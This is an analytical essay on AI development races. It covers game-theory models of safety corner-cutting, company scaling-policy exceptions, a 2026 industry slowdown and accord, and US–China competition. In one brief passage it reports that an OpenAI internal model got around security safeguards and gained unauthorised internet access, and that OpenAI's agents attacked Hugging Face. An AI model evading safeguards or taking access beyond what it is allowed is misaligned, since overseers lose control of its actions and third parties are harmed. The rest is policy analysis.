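With an enmity of 0.5, the race is more dangerous when teams know only their own capability than when they know everyone's, because a weak team then cuts its safety to catch up with rivals that may be even weaker. In this case extra teams can also reduce the danger if skill matters enough, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

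The risk also falls when skill matters more than cutting corners on safety. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 1, the chance of disaster for two fully informed teams with an enmity of 1 would fall from 67% to 30%. This depends mostly on the technology, so nobody can do much to change it.

These results depend on the assumption that each team chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to the others later. Under this assumption, no team can offer to slow down if its rivals do the same, or speed up again if they cheat.

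Teams could still agree beforehand to make losing less painful. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a promise by every developer to give away a share t of any enormous profits from AI. If d is how much the firms mind the money going to the chosen causes, on the same scale as enmity, the promise changes enmity to

e × (1 − t) ÷ (1 − t × d)

If the firms promise half their profits to causes they all value fully (d = 0), enmity halves. In the example with a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster then falls from 70% to 40%. If d is 0.4, the same promise lowers the chance only to 52%.

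Bova and colleagues found that firms often gain from such a promise, especially when the race is most dangerous. But in their design the promise takes effect only if every competitor joins, and the firms have to trust the winner to pay. A company that had just built the world's most powerful technology might be able to ignore the courts.

### Whether a shared disaster deters anyone

It seems natural that a big enough disaster would deter everyone, as nuclear weapons are supposed to. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first circulated in December 2025, argues that it would not. A simplified version of the argument compares launching an AI now with waiting. A developer that launches wins a prize worth V unless there is a disaster, which has probability p and costs it D. If it waits, its rival launches with the same chance of disaster, and the developer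 gets no prize:

value of launching = (1 − p) × V − p × D

value of waiting = −p × D

The cost of the disaster appears on both sides, so it drops out of the comparison. Launching is better however large D is.

Tan's full model covers when developers launch. A larger D widens the "suicide region", Tan's name for the range of conditions in which developers launch even though they expect to lose by launching. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because they do not reduce the winner's prize.

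The crucial assumption is that the rival will launch anyway. Suppose instead that there is a chance q that waiting would persuade the rival to wait too. Launching is then better only if

(1 − p) × V > q × p × D

If p is 20% and q is 10%, a developer should wait if it would lose more than 40 times the value of the prize in the disaster. Shareholders can lose only what they own, so their loss is unlikely to be that large. But the people who run the company could also lose their lives, and might well consider that loss large enough.

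Tan reports that Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon found in 2025 that two players can cooperate stably if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that they modelled the choice before a race begins, and that once it is under way each player must expect the other to speed up. This reply assumes that companies won't respond to a rival's restraint, which is the point in dispute. Mathematics can't settle it because it depends on how companies actually behave.

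### When slowing down can be stable

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms that can watch and respond to each other. Each firm can change its development speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of full speed. There is no risk as long as neither firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. Once either does, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

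A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI advances at full speed and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. If the risk is constant once AI is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on two thresholds:

lower threshold = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper threshold = (1 − g) × α

Suppose α is 30% a year, β is 25%, and safety advances at half of full speed:

| Yearly risk once AI is ahead of safety | Stable behaviour |
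|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Both race, and a permanent slowdown cannot last |
| 2.5% to 15% | Both race or both keep pace with safety, depending on what they expect of each other |
| Above 15% | Both keep pace with safety, and constant racing is not stable |

Below the lower threshold, a firm earns more by racing forever than by pacing forever, even after allowing for the risk, so it would break any agreement to slow down. Above the upper threshold, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing. Between the thresholds, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither wants to slow down alone. They can sustain a slowdown if each threatens to race forever once the other starts racing again.

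The firms count only their own lost profits, so in this example they would race at a 2% annual risk of disaster, even though that adds up to about an 18% chance within ten years. A moderate risk can therefore be more dangerous than a high one, because it does not deter the firms from racing.

Secrecy makes a slowdown harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its progress for six months, it can work at full speed while its rival works at half speed, and gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before the rival notices. In the middle range, a slowdown is stable only if firms can detect a rival's progress soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in letting outside evaluators track the models that companies use internally.

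Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite about information. In their model, teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only make them cut corners. When firms can respond to each other, the same information also lets them detect when a rival breaks an agreement. Evaluators could help most by reporting whether a company has kept to an agreed pace, without revealing exactly how far ahead it is.

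Fudenberg and Koh make some optimistic assumptions. They model a race between only two firms, in which safety research advances no matter how little the firms spend on it, and a firm that does not get ahead of that research runs no risk. In reality, companies do much of the safety research themselves and do not know exactly where the safe limit is.

### Putting numbers on the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) uses scenario numbers to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. The race runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses top human experts in every field. In the model, each company divides its computing power between research on stronger models, safety and customers, and a catastrophe at any company wipes out the value of all of them.

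| Scenario | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies race | 15 months | 81% |
| A common rule limits all three companies | 69 months | 6% |

Gan explains the gap between racing and the common rule by asking how much safer an extra month must make things before a company will accept the delay. With N companies, the required reduction in total risk is

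N × r + k × (N − 1) × z

Here r is the monthly discount rate, k is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning, and z is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. In the main scenario, N is 3, r is 0.25%, k is 7.5% and z is one half, so the required reduction is about 8.3 percentage points a month. (Total risk here is the sum of the monthly risks, so it can exceed 100%.) If the companies all followed one rule that maximised their joint value, a reduction of 0.25 points a month would be enough, because one of them gets the prize however fast they go.

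One company can't achieve much by slowing down alone. If it slows to the pace the common rule would set, the other two slow only a little, reducing the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve.

Competition also reduces the benefit of more safety work. If all three companies raise the share of their computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, partly because they respond by racing faster. Under a common rule, the chance would be 4% with the same safety work.

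Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, then works out how strong the competition must be to explain that share, so the model does not predict how fast companies race. The 75% risk at full speed comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data. If that risk is 25% instead, a shared rule lowers it to about 4%, which is still a large benefit.

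But if the risk is below about 12%, competition can't explain the assumed speed, however strong it is. Surveys of AI researchers cited by Gan give typical estimates of only 5 to 10%. These estimates may not be comparable to the 12% threshold, since they don't assume that companies race at full speed.

The 69-month figure is also less realistic than it looks. The common rule would cut research to 0.06% of the companies' computing power, which is nearly a halt. Research still finishes because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so by the end 0.06% is about three times as much as the racing companies used for research at the start. Companies might not keep buying chips at that rate if they could hardly use them to build better models.

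Gan also finds that companies would slow down voluntarily if each one published every research finding immediately, since none could then get ahead. This would be a poor way to prevent misuse, because the findings would also reach attackers. Gan acknowledges that the findings would reach foreign competitors.

### The pause promise of 2023 and its removal

The companies' policies show these incentives in practice. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of danger and the safeguards each one required. The company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

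The promise had an exception for rivals. In an October 2024 revision, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same level of danger without them, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. This is close to Tan's argument that a possible disaster does not affect the decision if someone else will create the same risk anyway.

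In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development on its own. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. According to Time, Anthropic still promised in the new policy to delay development, but only if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

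Rivals had similar exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its safety framework that its measures would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones.

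Each exception is reasonable alone, but together they could lead companies to relax their safeguards one after another. If one company does so because it believes a rival already has, a third can cite both to justify doing the same. Companies know little about one another's unreleased models, so the first to act could be wrong about its rival. OpenAI has promised to announce any change, which would help other companies check its reasons but would also give them grounds to relax their own rules.

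### The slowdown of autumn 2026

Pressure to slow down grew during 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea.

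That month OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor and an independent committee of the company's board would then check the results.

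Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. It also has no penalties or limit on speed. Gan therefore expects it to reduce risk somewhat through better safety work, but not to slow the race.

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading companies, no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Axios did not show how common these views are, but these employees know more than outsiders about the unreleased models.

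Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The company may extend the release delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

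The pause is only partial. Smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for some of the lost time, as Amodei acknowledged in a note cited by UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days when a new model is significantly more powerful.

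OpenAI has committed to less. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and called for shared safety standards. Lotz describes both as proposals. OpenAI has signed the accord and delayed training once, but neither step binds it to slow down again.

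Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much Anthropic's six-week delay would reduce the risk. When companies race, a one-month delay by all three lowers the total risk by 8.3 percentage points. A six-week delay by all three would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%, while a delay by only one would lower it to about 74%. The true effect could be larger if the company uses the time unusually well, for example to prevent theft of its models.

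### Which model fits the record

Events up to February 2026 fit the more pessimistic models. Anthropic gave up its promise because its rivals would not wait, and the exceptions in the companies' policies follow the same logic, that someone else will take the risk anyway.

The events of the autumn are harder to explain with those models. Tan predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, but OpenAI delayed training after a security failure that was much less serious than a disaster. The model of Armstrong and colleagues cannot represent companies that change course, since each team chooses only once.

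Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, in which both racing and pacing are stable, seems to fit best. In that range, companies may race for years and then slow down together if they come to expect restraint from one another. Greater fear of a disaster would also push them towards pacing. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outside experts with much the same access as employees, who could make cheating easier to detect.

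This evidence is still weak, because the slowdowns have been short and involved only two companies. Anthropic might also have wanted six weeks to improve its security regardless of what its rivals did. A company that kept waiting while a competitor overtook it would be better evidence.

All these models assume that slowing down costs a company money. Amodei described the delays as costly, but Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% at the market open after the announcement. One morning's trading isn't enough to tell why, but investors may have thought that the delay made an expensive accident less likely, or that the rules Amodei wants would hold back smaller rivals. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics, including the investor Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow, who warn that government limits could mainly protect the leading firms.

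The critics' concern is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down can look much like a cartel. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. Governments could reduce the danger by setting the limits themselves and letting companies agree on safety but not on prices.

### Staying at the frontier to raise standards

Anthropic's founders believed that AI could be extremely dangerous, yet they started a company that builds it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains this decision as a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company at the frontier can publish safety methods for others to copy, and its good practices can put pressure on rivals.

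Amodei gives recruitment as an example. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

There is some evidence for this influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within about eight months of Anthropic's 2023 policy. But the British government was also asking companies for such policies at the time, so they can't be credited to Anthropic alone. Competitors can also influence Anthropic, which named them as a reason for weakening its policy in 2026.

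Amodei admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. The main objection in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) is that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If even the best company's safety is far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the improvement in safety is not worth the faster race. Mowshowitz also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can raise standards from second place.

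Other critics have gone further. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The protesters wanted a ban on using AI to build more capable AI with little human guidance.

The race models indicate roughly how much influence the strategy needs. In Gan's main scenario, adding a third company raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. To offset this increase, that company would have to persuade the industry to cut its total risk by nearly half.

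This comparison is probably too harsh on Anthropic. If Anthropic closed, much of its staff and many of its customers would move to its rivals and strengthen them. But the comparison shows that setting a good example is not enough unless rivals change their behavior substantially.

Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier is most convincing when it leads to rules that bind every developer. Amodei now wants laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed, and says that only law can ensure that most companies comply. If Congress passed such laws partly because a leading developer had asked for them, Anthropic would have achieved something that a small research group probably could not. Without such laws, Anthropic will have sped up the race and gained only promises that any company can withdraw.

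OpenAI argues that competition between several companies at the frontier drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge as a remedy for the race. A single developer would have no rival to beat, but it might also have nobody able to check its power. A limit on the speed of development that applied to every company would reduce the pressure to race without leaving only one company.

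### The national-security case for racing

The other main argument is that authoritarian countries will get ahead if democratic ones slow down. Amodei rejects a full pause for this reason, writing that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The argument is strongest for military and hacking abilities, because a country that fell behind in these might be unable to defend itself. The cyber capabilities of the latest models make this a practical concern.

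In Armstrong and colleagues' model, people who hold this view have an enmity close to 1. If they are also right that the race is close, the model predicts a very dangerous result. Fear of China may be justified, but it also makes a disaster more likely.

A country with a large lead in AI can slow down to work on safety and still stay ahead. The best downloadable models, many of them Chinese, are only 4 to 7 months behind the best American models in hacking ability, so a six-week delay by every American company would use up roughly a fifth to a third of the lead. A one-year pause would use up all of it unless China slowed down too. But Chinese developers learn from American releases, so delaying those releases might slow them somewhat.

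These numbers support Amodei's position on this point better than either extreme. The United States can risk delays of weeks, and perhaps a few months, without China's agreement. It can't use a long pause to solve the hardest safety problems unless it also slows China down or reaches an agreement with it.

Amodei hopes the United States can keep its controls on exports of advanced chips while negotiating with China on safety. Mowshowitz agrees that there are other ways to restrain China and that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The chip controls could make China less willing to cooperate, but they could also give it a reason to negotiate if it expected to fall further behind without a deal.

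Racing can also weaken national security directly. A company that hurries may protect its models poorly, and a foreign government that steals one gains the same abilities without doing the research. To help prevent this, Anthropic is using part of its delay to set up more secure computing systems. An accident could be just as damaging, since an AI that disabled American power stations would cause the same harm as an enemy attack on them.

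An agreement would last only if each country could see whether the other was keeping to it. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but governments would probably hide military AI for longer than companies hide their products. After the Chinese president's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither government would learn from it how fast the other was developing AI.
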